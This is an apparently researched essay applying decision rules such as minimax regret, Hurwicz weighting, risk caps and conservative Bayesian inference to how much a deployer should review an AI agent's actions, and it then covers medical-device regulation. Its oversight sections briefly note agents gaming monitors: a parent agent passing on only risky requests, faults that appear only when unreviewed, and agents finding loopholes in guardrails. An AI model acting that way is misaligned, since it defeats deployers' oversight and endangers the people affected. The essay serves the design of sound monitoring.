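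*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) notes that ambiguity aversion can favor hedging. The running example offers no hedge because review costs $2 at every error rate. But suppose waiting for approval is expensive exactly when errors are rare. Review then costs $11 at the low error rate and $2 at the high one, while no review costs 50 cents and $10. (Dollar figures here and below are illustrative.) A deployer that guards against every prior over the two error rates would leave 49% of actions unsupervised, for an average cost of about $5.89 at either rate.

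When test results arrive, the deployer can update every prior in the set and use the highest posterior mean. Statisticians call this conditional Γ-minimax. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* shows that it amounts to choosing a complete plan in advance under an enlarged set of beliefs. The prior that changes most slowly then determines how many clean actions the deployer needs. Of the three beta priors with a mean of 1%, the most firmly held required more than 4,000, so a deployer holding all three needs that many. If the set includes a prior that assigns all its probability to a 1% error rate, no amount of evidence will be enough.

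The rule does help with the fault that tests can't reveal. A deployer who knows only that the fault's probability is between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 uses the higher figure and so keeps reviewing the AI's actions.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone who meets their conditions acts as if they had a particular set of priors, but the theorem doesn't determine which set a deployer should use. A deployer could reasonably collect priors from colleagues who know the agent and keep those that still seem plausible after questioning. This set is easier to defend than a single prior, although the decision then depends only on the most pessimistic prior in it.

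### Weighting the worst and best cases

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a simpler compromise in 1951, for people with too little evidence to assign any probabilities. His rule gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α, then selects the option with the best weighted average. In the running example, skipping review scores 10α + 0.5(1 − α) and full review scores 2. Skipping review has the lower (better) score only if α is below 1.5/9.5, or about 0.16.

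Minimax regret left the same fraction of actions unsupervised, and the reason is geometric. The loss from an unsupervised action rises in a straight line with p, so weighting its two ends by α and 1 − α gives the loss at an error rate of p_low + α(p_high − p_low). That rate is below p* when

α < (p* − p_low) / (p_high − p_low)

The right-hand side is the break-even rate's position within the range, which is also the formula for the minimax-regret share. Under a uniform prior, it also equals the probability that skipping review is the better choice, because such a prior gives each part of the range a probability proportional to its length.

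The three numbers match, but the rules lead to different amounts of review. With a uniform prior, skipping review has a 16% chance of being the better choice, but the expected-value rule still reviews every action. Minimax regret leaves 16% of actions unsupervised, while Hurwicz's rule leaves either all actions or none unsupervised. The probability matches the other two numbers because the prior treats the possible error rates as equally likely. If the deployer instead assumes that the number of actions per harmful action is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 2,000, skipping review has a 79% chance of being better.

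Hurwicz, later with Kenneth Arrow, also proved that some innocent-looking conditions force a decision-maker to consider only the best and worst cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof, which works like this for two settings and three possible states:

| Setting | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.50 | $0.50 | $10 |
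| B | $10 | $10 | $0.50 |

Setting A costs 50 cents in states 1 and 2 and $10 in state 3, and setting B costs $10 in states 1 and 2 and 50 cents in state 3. Each setting costs the same in state 1 as in state 2, so one condition lets us merge those states. Each setting then costs 50 cents in one state and $10 in the other. Another condition says that the labels on states don't matter, so A and B are equally good. For the same reason, B is as good as a setting C that costs 50 cents in state 1 and $10 in the other two. So A and C are equally good, even though A never costs more than C and is $9.50 cheaper in state 2.

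This is a serious problem because it conflicts with the dominance principle, which nearly everyone accepts. According to the post, the focus on extremes is too restrictive. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has recast the theorem as an impossibility result. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) also gives weight to the cases between the extremes, but the deployer then has more weights to choose.

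Hurwicz's rule does better than Wald's when testing is possible. Requiring 1,500 clean tests before any unsupervised action costs $1.29 per action at best and $2.01 at worst. Under Hurwicz's rule, this policy beats both full review and no review when α, the weight on the worst case, is between about 9% and 98%. Wald's rule sets α to 100%, which rules out the policy.

α-maxmin expected utility, which *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) discusses, applies the same weighting to the worst and best expected values across a set of priors. With the two uniform priors, skipping review is the best option if the more pessimistic prior gets a weight below about 12%.

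Nobody has a good method for choosing α, and observed behaviour gives little help. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve ran betting experiments based on Ellsberg's and found that treating the unknown possibilities as equally likely predicted people's choices better than Hurwicz's rule did. A deployer doesn't need to name an exact value here, because any weight of a fifth or more on the worst case favours reviewing everything. But the chosen α is still hard to defend to a customer who bears the harm and would have chosen a more cautious value.

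### Putting a cap on severe harm

A capped rule chooses the option with the highest expected value among those that keep the probability of severe harm below a limit, δ. In *Safety First and Hedging* (1955), the economist Lester Telser proposed such a rule for investors and traders, who would maximize expected income while limiting the chance of a very low income.

Suppose that one harmful action in 100 is severe, and the deployer will accept at most a 1% chance of any severe harm in a batch of 10,000 actions. If the prior's mean is 0.15%, the deployer would review nothing under the expected-value rule alone. With the cap, each unsupervised action uses up 0.0015 percentage points of the 1%, so the deployer can leave 666 actions unsupervised and has to review the rest. If it calculates the cap at p_high instead, it can leave only 100, so the number still depends on how the deployer handles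 its uncertainty about p.

Sometimes even reviewing every action won't satisfy the cap. If reviewers miss half of the harmful actions and p is 0.15%, reviewing all 10,000 actions still leaves about a 7% chance of severe harm, so the deployer would have to run fewer actions.

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a cap on the total risk of catastrophe from agents that create helper agents. Helpers can search freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't cause the harm in question. When one asks to do something irreversible, the system assigns the request an allowance, which must be at least its probability of causing a catastrophe. The system subtracts each allowance from a risk budget, δ, and approves nothing more once the budget runs out. This keeps the chance of at least one catastrophe at or below δ, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the individual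 chances, even if the failures are correlated.

The rule depends on accurate allowances, and the way requests reach the gate can make them wrong. In Wang's example, half of the possible requests are harmless and half cause harm with probability 2r. A monitor that reports r for every request is right on average, but if the parent agent passes on only the risky ones, the true risk is twice the allowance. Wang therefore requires each allowance to be valid given everything used to select the request, and warns that a trained monitor's score doesn't guarantee this.

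Adding up the chances can also be needlessly pessimistic. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) instead finds the highest probability of an unsafe result across all joint distributions that fit the known facts. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, and an action gets through only if both miss it. The combined miss rate is 1% if the misses are independent but could be as high as 10%. The sound bound is therefore 10% unless the deployer knows more.

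An older proposal caps the average loss rather than the probability of a disaster. In *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, Hodges and Lehmann (1952) minimize average loss under a guessed prior, but only among policies whose worst average loss is within a fixed amount of the best achievable. In the running example, the best achievable worst case is $2. A deployer who allows 40 cents more needs 2 + 8u to be at most 2.40, so u is at most 5%. If its prior has a mean of 0.15%, it leaves 5% unsupervised. Even a badly wrong prior raises the worst-case average loss by at most 40 cents per action, which makes the rule attractive when nobody fully trusts the prior.

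Other industries already have limits on the risk of severe harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits for AI. A public limit makes it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing its own results.

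So δ has a better claim to legitimacy than α, but compliance with it is harder to check. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, and worry that a cap would reward companies for producing low estimates. They recommend using caps mainly to help set capability thresholds, which trigger safety measures when a model can do certain dangerous things. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers still mostly rely on capability thresholds. A cap also needs a fixed scope, because a 1% chance of disaster per batch becomes about a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 100 independent batches.

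### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often have some justified beliefs about its failure rate, but not enough for a full prior. Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference for this situation in 2011, and Lorenzo Strigini and others later extended it. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that is least favorable to the claim being assessed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to systems that have had a few failures and applies it to self-driving cars.

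Suppose a deployer is 90% confident, before testing, that p is at most 0.05%, and believes nothing more specific. It wants 95% confidence that p is at most the break-even rate of 0.2%. After n clean actions, Bayes' theorem weights each possible error rate x by (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises. The least favorable prior follows in two steps:

1. The 90% supports the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it at 0.05%, the highest rate allowed, where clean actions support it least.
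2. The other 10% does most damage just above 0.2%. Anywhere lower it would support the claim, and anywhere higher the clean actions would count against it faster.

The confidence that p is at most 0.2% is then at least

0.9 × 0.9995ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9995ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.998ⁿ)

Setting this to 95% means the odds must rise from 9 to 19, so (0.9995/0.998)ⁿ = 19/9 and n is about 498. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' general theorem that the worst prior always has just two points. The upper-bound rule needed about 1,500 clean actions.

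| Prior confidence that p is at most 0.05% | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3,424 |
| 50% | 1,961 |
| 90% | 498 |

The method needs fewer tests than the upper-bound rule only if the prior confidence is above about two-thirds. This belief also can't support a claim that p is below 0.05%, however many clean actions the agent completes.

After a single harmful action, the deployer needs more evidence to prove the claim if it allows for a better agent. It needs about 1,420 actions in total if it is sure that p is at least 0.05%, but about 3,040 if p might be as low as 0.001%. In the second case, the worst prior now puts the 90% at 0.001%, because an agent that good would hardly ever have made the error.

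Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe the method as a special case of the worst-average approach, with "accept" and "reject" as the options. They stress that it is conservative only relative to a particular claim. This matters in the running example. Under the same 90% belief, any prior on the range has a mean of at most 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.145%. That is below break-even, so a deployer using maxmin expected utility would stop reviewing before the first test. The 498 actions come from the demand for 95% confidence, which does not depend on the costs of review and harm.

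Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on design checks, simulations and the record of similar systems, meaning the share of those passing similar checks that turned out to be as safe as hoped. This makes prior confidence the easiest of these parameters to defend with evidence, at least in industries with long records. A deployer with only three earlier models to look at can't justify a prior confidence of 90%, and it can't count the same clean tests twice, first to set the prior and then to update it.

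The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that the more tests there are, the more this assumption overstates the resulting confidence.

### The worst case among plausible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes. The guardrail estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high. They consider a set of theories about the world, one of which is correct. A majority vote among the theories could miss a danger that only the correct one predicts. Using the highest estimate of harm from any theory can't underestimate the danger, but it allows a single far-fetched theory to block an action.

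As a compromise, the guardrail sets its bound on harm to the highest probability of harm that any still-plausible theory predicts. As data arrive, it updates the probability of each theory and ranks them from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the total probability of all theories ranked at or above it. (This α is unrelated to Hurwicz's weight.)

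The guarantee works because the true theory generated the data, so its probability is unlikely to fall far. Bengio and colleagues show that the chance that it ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ, even if the data aren't independent. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at every step and the highest prediction in the set is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

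Suppose a deployer assigns 90% probability to the theory that an agent errs 0.05% of the time and 10% to the theory that it errs 1% of the time. The deployer wants to be 95% sure of never dropping the true theory, so δ = 5% and α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%. It reviews every action until the probability of the 1% theory falls below that cutoff, which takes about 325 clean actions. An agent that errs 1% of the time would get through 325 clean actions only 3.8% of the time, which is within the 5% limit. The expected-value rule would never have reviewed any actions, because the mean error rate under the prior is 0.145%.

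With more theories, keeping the guarantee means giving up more reward. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten possible actions, where too high a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% assurance would need an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. When α was close to one, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

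The cutoff can also make the guardrail less cautious than the expected-value rule. Suppose the deployer has nearly ruled out the 1% theory but assigns a 0.4% probability to a hidden fault that makes the agent err half the time. The mean error rate is then about 0.25%, so the expected-value rule requires review. But with α just under 0.5%, the guardrail drops the fault from its set and lets the agent act. The guarantee doesn't cover a theory this improbable unless the deployer lowers α.

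Choosing α therefore means deciding how improbable a theory must be before the deployer ignores it, however much harm it predicts. A deployer can justify the δ part as an accepted failure rate, much like a cap. The other part is the true theory's prior probability, which nobody knows and which is zero if that theory isn't on the list. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit overcaution and stop an agent from finding loopholes in the guardrail's estimates.

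## Repeated decisions, learning and faults shared by many copies

So far, we have assumed that the deployer sets the unsupervised share once, but in practice the deployer resets it as tasks change and new versions of the agent arrive. Repetition makes review more valuable, because checking an action also provides evidence about the error rate for later decisions.

### Review as measurement

Reviewing an action before it runs shows the deployer whether it would have done harm. Without review, the deployer finds out only if the harm comes to light, and a wrong figure in a report may go unnoticed for years. A deployer who stops reviewing therefore also stops measuring the rate of harm, p. Suppose it has established that p is at most 0.1%, but thinks p could grow by up to half each month as the agent's work changes. After two months without checks, the upper bound is 0.225%, above the break-even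 rate of 0.2%.

A random audit prevents this. If the deployer checks a random 5% of 100,000 actions and finds six harmful ones, it can multiply by 20 to estimate 120 harmful actions in total, a rate of 0.12%. The estimate is right on average only if the deployer picks the actions at random and the agent can't tell which ones will be checked. It is also imprecise, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.24%, so this audit would not satisfy the upper-bound rule.

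Information can be valuable enough to change the first decision. The deployer who sees a 10.5% chance that the error rate is 1%, and otherwise expects 0.05%, has a mean estimate of 0.15%. Over 10,000 actions, it expects to lose $15,000 without review, compared with $20,000 if it reviews everything (dollar figures in this section are illustrative). If it knew the true rate, it would save $8 per action by reviewing when the rate is 1%, which it thinks has a 10.5% chance of being true. Perfect information is therefore worth about 84 cents per action, or $8,400 in total.

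The deployer can get most of this by reviewing the first 250 actions and continuing to review only if it finds a harmful one. Those reviews cost $125 more than the expected harm they prevent. An agent with a 1% error rate would take no harmful actions in the first 250 only 8% of the time, while one with a 0.05% rate would do so 88% of the time. The expected total cost falls from $15,000 to about $9,100. So under the expected-value rule, no review is best for a single decision, but starting with review is best if the agent will take more than about 450 actions. Staged autonomy in AI prescribing follows the same logic.

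This calculation assumes that unsupervised errors go undetected. If every harmful action were detected immediately, the deployer could learn just as much by leaving the first 250 actions unsupervised, and would save the $125.

### Waiting when harm can't be undone

Suppose an agent has copied a company's records to a new system and asks to delete the originals. Deleting them now saves $5,000 this quarter. After that, deletion is worth $20,000 if the copies are sound and costs $40,000 if they are corrupt, which the deployer thinks has a 20% chance. The expected value of deleting now is

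5,000 + 0.8 × 20,000 − 0.2 × 40,000 = $13,000

Never deleting is worth $0, so a deployer comparing only these two options deletes the originals. But if staff will find out within the quarter whether the copies are sound, the deployer can wait and delete only if they are. Waiting is worth 0.8 × $20,000 = $16,000, even though it gives up the first $5,000.

Economists worked out this argument for wilderness that a developer might build on. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, showed that the chance to learn favors delaying an irreversible step. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short derivation. The option value of waiting is the expected value of choosing after the facts are known, minus the value of the best choice made without them:

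E[max(delete, keep)] − max(E[delete], E[keep])

In the example, this is $16,000 − $8,000 = $8,000. It can't be negative and doesn't depend on disliking risk, so the expected-value rule can justify this kind of caution without the worst-case rule.

Learning improves the deployer's position by only $3,000, not the full $8,000, because without the chance to learn it would have deleted the records at once and expected $13,000. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes option value from the value of information in the whole decision. In *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, the OECD prefers to use the term for the smaller figure.

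The argument for waiting holds only if uncertainty, irreversibility and learning are all present. If another quarter would reveal nothing about the copies, waiting would be worth $8,000 and the deployer should delete now. The same applies to a fault that appears only when nobody is reviewing. Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where waiting avoids irrecoverable spending but allows more warming.

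Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that are linear in the amount developed. The loss in the model used here is linear in the unsupervised share, so it fits the second case. Later economists found exceptions for other kinds of benefit, but Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that the real exceptions are special cases of little practical importance.

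### Agents that ask for help

An agent might also decide when to ask for a review, and ask less often as it learns. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a new situation at each of T steps. It can act, or it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each step carries some probability of catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's chance of doing so.

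The main assumptions are:

1. The mentor always follows the same policy.
2. The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless.
3. Advice carries over to similar situations. If two situations are a distance d apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Ld, for some constant L.

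The agent asks at random with a small probability, which teaches it the mentor's policy and keeps its mistakes few. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from any earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. This keeps each remaining mistake small. Plaut and colleagues prove that as T grows, the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks both fall towards zero. The usual guarantee in learning theory is only that average regret per step will vanish, which would still allow a catastrophe.

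Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents whose actions permanently change the situations they face later. The agent avoids catastrophe and also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, but the guarantee takes hold very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. With n = 10, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

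Without the assumption that limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, so that the agent learns nothing about the others from advice about one. The agent never asks about most regions and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain. Without the third assumption, a single mistake could be fatal, and learning is again impossible in general.

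The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing detector can do. The guarantee is only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor. A bored reviewer who approves half of the harmful actions teaches the agent to take them. A reviewer whose attention fades as errors become rarer doesn't have a fixed policy.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has nobody to ask and can only act or abstain. Abstaining is safe but reveals nothing about what the action would have done. An agent that experiments however unfamiliar the situation can have infinite expected regret. One that experiments only in situations close to familiar ones can learn safely, but if every situation is far from familiar, it can do no better than always abstain. This is a good reason to review risky actions rather than simply block them. Blocking prevents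 the same harm, but the deployer never finds out whether the action would have been harmful.

### Plans that minimax regret abandons

A deployer making a series of decisions needs a rule whose plans it will still want to follow later. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, show that minimax regret can fail to provide this. In their example, a student with an exam in two days uses the rule and plans to play today and study tomorrow, but the next day, applying the same rule leads her to play again.

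A deployer can put off audits in the same way. Suppose auditing costs $4,000 a quarter and, once started, runs until the end of the second quarter. Going without audits causes $10,000 of harm in the first quarter and $6,000 in the second if the error rate is high, and no harm if it is low.

| Plan | Cost if the error rate is low | Cost if it is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
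| Start next quarter | $4,000 | $14,000 | $6,000 |
| Never start | $0 | $16,000 | $8,000 |

The deployer plans to start next quarter. When that quarter arrives, the deployer can no longer choose the plan of starting immediately, so it compares only the two remaining plans. Starting that quarter has a largest regret of $4,000 and never starting has one of $2,000, so the deployer never starts, although it has learned nothing new.

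Halpern and Leung prove that keeping the missed option in the comparison, even though it is no longer available, prevents such reversals as long as no new information arrives. In the example, the largest regret would still be $6,000 for starting next quarter and $8,000 for never starting, so the deployer would keep to its plan.

New information can cause a reversal even if the deployer keeps every option in the comparison. Under the earlier plan, the deployer runs 1,500 test actions and stops reviewing if at most two are harmful. If none are harmful, a deployer who applies minimax regret afresh to harm rates from 0.05% to 1% will again leave only 16% of actions unsupervised, because a clean run doesn't strictly rule out any rate in that range. Halpern and Leung describe the same problem with a coin of unknown bias, where one common way of updating a set of probabilities leaves the set unchanged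 after 100 flips.

Their remedy is to weight each possibility by how well it explains the data. After 1,500 clean actions, a deployer doing this would leave about 98% of actions unsupervised. Weighting doesn't prevent every reversal, though. In another of their examples, the student plans to study on the second day, but once she learns whether the exam is hard or easy, she prefers to play in either case. Expected-value maximisers who update by Bayes' theorem never reverse in this way, which is an advantage in repeated decisions. A deployer who prefers minimax regret should choose its pass mark before the test and commit to it.

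### One fault in every copy

Suppose copies of an agent take a million actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of doing harm. The expected number of harmful actions is 1,000, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. Suppose instead that there is a 0.1% chance that all the copies share a fault that makes every action harmful. The expected number is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. At $1,000 per harmful action, the expected loss is $1 million in both cases, but the shared fault could cost $1 billion.

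The effect differs greatly between the rules. The last row of the table adds a 0.01% limit on the chance of losing more than $100 million.

| Rule | Independent errors | Possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Review nothing | Review nothing |
| Worst case | Review nothing | Review everything |
| Minimax regret | Review nothing | Leave 0.2% unsupervised |
| Expected value with a cap | Review nothing | Leave at most 10% unsupervised |

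The worst-case and minimax-regret rules account for the shared fault only if the deployer treats its presence as an unknown state, with an error rate of either 0 or 100%. If the deployer averages over the fault first and enters a known error rate of 0.1%, both rules lead to no review. The wording of a cap also matters, because a cap on the chance of *any* harmful action would be easier to meet with the shared fault, which leaves a 99.9% chance of no harm, than with independent errors, which make some harm practically certain.

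The expected-value rule is wrong to ignore the difference only if a million simultaneous errors do more than a million times as much harm as one. They may, because a company's staff can repair 1,000 mistakes spread over a year but not a million at once. Reviewing everything in this example costs $2 million, twice the expected loss, so it is worthwhile if the shared fault would do more than $2 billion of harm.

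Bankruptcy can reverse a company's preference. A company with $50 million can't lose more than that, so the shared fault costs it only $50,000 on average, compared with $1 million for independent errors. Its customers and creditors bear the rest. A company looking only at its own losses would therefore prefer the shared fault, even though it is more dangerous for everyone else.

Audits work much better against a shared fault than against independent errors. If the fault affects every action from the start, reviewing one action is enough to expose it. If it appears later, a random audit of one action in 1,000 will catch it after about 1,000 harmful actions on average, limiting the expected loss from the fault to about $1 million instead of as much as $1 billion. This audit costs $2,000 per million actions. It limits the loss only if the deployer can stop all the copies quickly and they don't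 all act at the same moment, which is a good reason to stagger their work.

### Evidence from an earlier version

When deploying a new version of an agent, a deployer must decide how much to rely on the old version's record. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this neglects useful evidence, since small changes seldom make a system much less reliable. They extend conservative Bayesian inference to include the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old.

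How high this confidence can be depends on the kind of change. It can be very high after adding an independent safety monitor, which should only remove failures. After a bug fix, it should reflect how often similar fixes have made things worse. It should be lowest after retraining an AI model, because training can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

In an example from Salako and colleagues, a company wants 95% confidence that its self-driving car causes at most one fatal event per 100 million miles in a new city. It is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that. Without evidence from elsewhere, the car must drive 75.5 million miles in the new city without a fatal event. If the company is 95% confident that the new city is no more dangerous than an old one, 460 million miles without a fatal event in the old city reduce this requirement to about 17 million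 by their formula. If it is only 80% confident, those miles don't reduce the requirement at all.

The same formula gives much smaller savings in the running example. A deployer who was 90% confident that p is at most 0.05% needed 498 clean actions to be 95% confident that p is at most 0.2%. Suppose the deployer has the same 90% confidence in both versions, is 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, and assumes that neither version's p is below 0.001%. The old version's record then reduces the number of clean actions needed from the new version to 446 at best, when the old version has completed about 560. If the old version has completed 5,000, the number needed from the new version rises to about 1,700.

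This strange result comes from the least favorable prior. Under that prior, the old version may be almost perfect while the new one just misses the target, and a long clean record makes an almost perfect old version more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject such a belief. They suggest that an assessor who gets an absurd worst case should check whether the evidence supports further beliefs that would rule it out.

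Their method still assumes independent failures, so it doesn't justify treating a million clean actions by copies of the old version as a million separate tests for a shared fault. For ordinary actions, testing the new version afresh is simpler, because 498 reviews cost less than $1,000. For the irreversible action with a break-even rate of 0.002%, the same calculation with every rate a hundred times lower requires about 50,000 reviews, which cost $100,000, so it is worth working out what conclusions the old record can support.

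## How medical device regulation handles uncertain error rates

Medical device makers and regulators often have to approve software without knowing its failure rate. The evidence they ask for shows which decision rule they are close to, though they rarely talk about minimax or priors.

### Assuming that software will fail

Manufacturers assess risk under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. They list the ways a device could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare the combination with a limit they set beforehand. This is close to the expected-value rule, since a severe harm can be acceptable if it is rare enough. If nobody can estimate the probability, the manufacturer has to evaluate the risk from the possible consequences alone.

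Software often falls into that category. An engineer can measure how fast a metal part wears out, but a programming mistake is present from the start and has no effect until a particular input triggers it. For this reason, the 2006 version of IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of failure when they classified software by risk. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, lists the three classes. Class A software cannot cause injury, class B software can cause an injury but not a serious one, and class C software can cause death or serious injury.

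When p is set to 100%, the class depends only on the severity of the harm. This is the worst-case rule with p_high at its maximum. It is tolerable here because the maker of class C software must do more design and testing work but can still sell the product. A regulator who made the same assumption when deciding whether to allow a product would have to reject a great deal of useful software.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) revised the standard in *Amendment 1* (2015). Under the current wording, the probability of a software failure "shall be assumed to be 1" only when choosing the safety class. According to the IEC, the changes to classification were meant to clarify the requirements and introduce a risk-based approach. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical software, had considered the old text a stumbling block, because a manufacturer analysing risk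 wants to estimate how likely a defect really is. This criticism seems right, because assuming a 100% failure rate treats a carefully tested program the same as a carelessly made one.

The risk-based part concerns protections outside the software. Suppose a mechanical stop limits the dose from a drug pump controlled by a program. The manufacturer still assumes that the program will fail, but if the stop would prevent a serious overdose, the program can go into a lower class. The stop reduces the harm without requiring any claim about p, much as a deployer following the worst-case rule would spend money on limiting an agent's permissions. The Johner Institute also describes a planned second edition that would replace the classes with levels of "process rigor".

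### More uncertainty where the need is greater

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks. For devices that need premarket approval, the law requires "reasonable" rather than absolute assurance of safety and effectiveness (National Law Review). The FDA explains in *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) that it accepts more uncertainty before approval when the likely benefit is large or patients lack good alternatives, and that it can ask for further data once the device is on sale. The document's worked examples are breakthrough devices and devices for small groups of patients, for whom a large trial may be impossible.

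A lack of alternatives matters under all three rules because it makes withholding the device more harmful, just as a higher review cost r raises the break-even error rate. The worst-case rule ignores a large possible benefit, but minimax regret and expected value count it, so the FDA's policy is closer to those two. But the guidance is non-binding and supplies no prior. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the FDA has also given its reviewers a worksheet of benefit and risk factors to make their decisions more consistent, though reviewers still have to judge each factor themselves.

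Regulators can accept more uncertainty by lowering the required confidence level. Showing that an error rate is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 error-free uses at 95% confidence, 1,150 at 90% and 800 at 80%. At 80% confidence, a device with an error rate right at the limit would pass 20% of the time, compared with 5% at 95% confidence. Patients with no other treatment might reasonably accept that risk, especially if the FDA can withdraw a device that later proves harmful.

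### An AI that diagnoses eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. It checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. As *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains, "autonomous" means no doctor reads the images at the point of care. The AI decides who should see a specialist, and the specialist makes the final diagnosis.

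The *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Certified photographers also took more detailed images of their eyes than the AI used, and a specialist reading centre graded these and found that 198 people had more than mild disease. The trial had preset goals for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the AI identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the AI clears.

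| Measure | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

A sensitivity goal of 85% allows at most 15% of cases to be missed. Applied to missed cases, the upper-bound rule requires the whole confidence interval for sensitivity to beat that goal. IDx-DR's interval beat the goal for specificity but not for sensitivity. It missed an estimated 12.8% of cases, and the upper end of the interval was 18.2%. The sensitivity goal was counted as exceeded in the trial, which is true only of the estimate. For missed cases, the evidence therefore supports either an upper-bound rule with a limit nearer 18% or treating the 12.8% estimate as exact.

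The stricter standard would have required the lower end of the interval to reach 85%. With the same estimated sensitivity, that would have taken about 890 people with the disease. At the trial's rate of disease, this means enrolling about 3,700 people instead of 900.

Authorising the device anyway was probably reasonable. Many people with diabetes never get an eye examination, partly because specialists are scarce, and a test that misses 18% of cases is much better than no test. It is worse than a specialist's examination, so the device's value depends on whether its users would otherwise have seen a specialist. The manufacturer also accepts liability by contract, which gives it a direct financial reason to avoid missed cases.

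Testing more patients would not have removed all the uncertainty about the error rate, because the rate also depends on how a case is defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which three retinal specialists graded the same images under two sets of criteria. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one set and 68% under the other, so it missed 9% or 32% of cases depending on the criteria.

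### An AI that decides how many radiologists look

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading (full results in Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026). In the AI group, an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

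A person still looked at every scan, so the AI never acted unsupervised, but it controlled the amount of supervision. Its score sorted the scans so that the second radiologist spent time on those most likely to show cancer.

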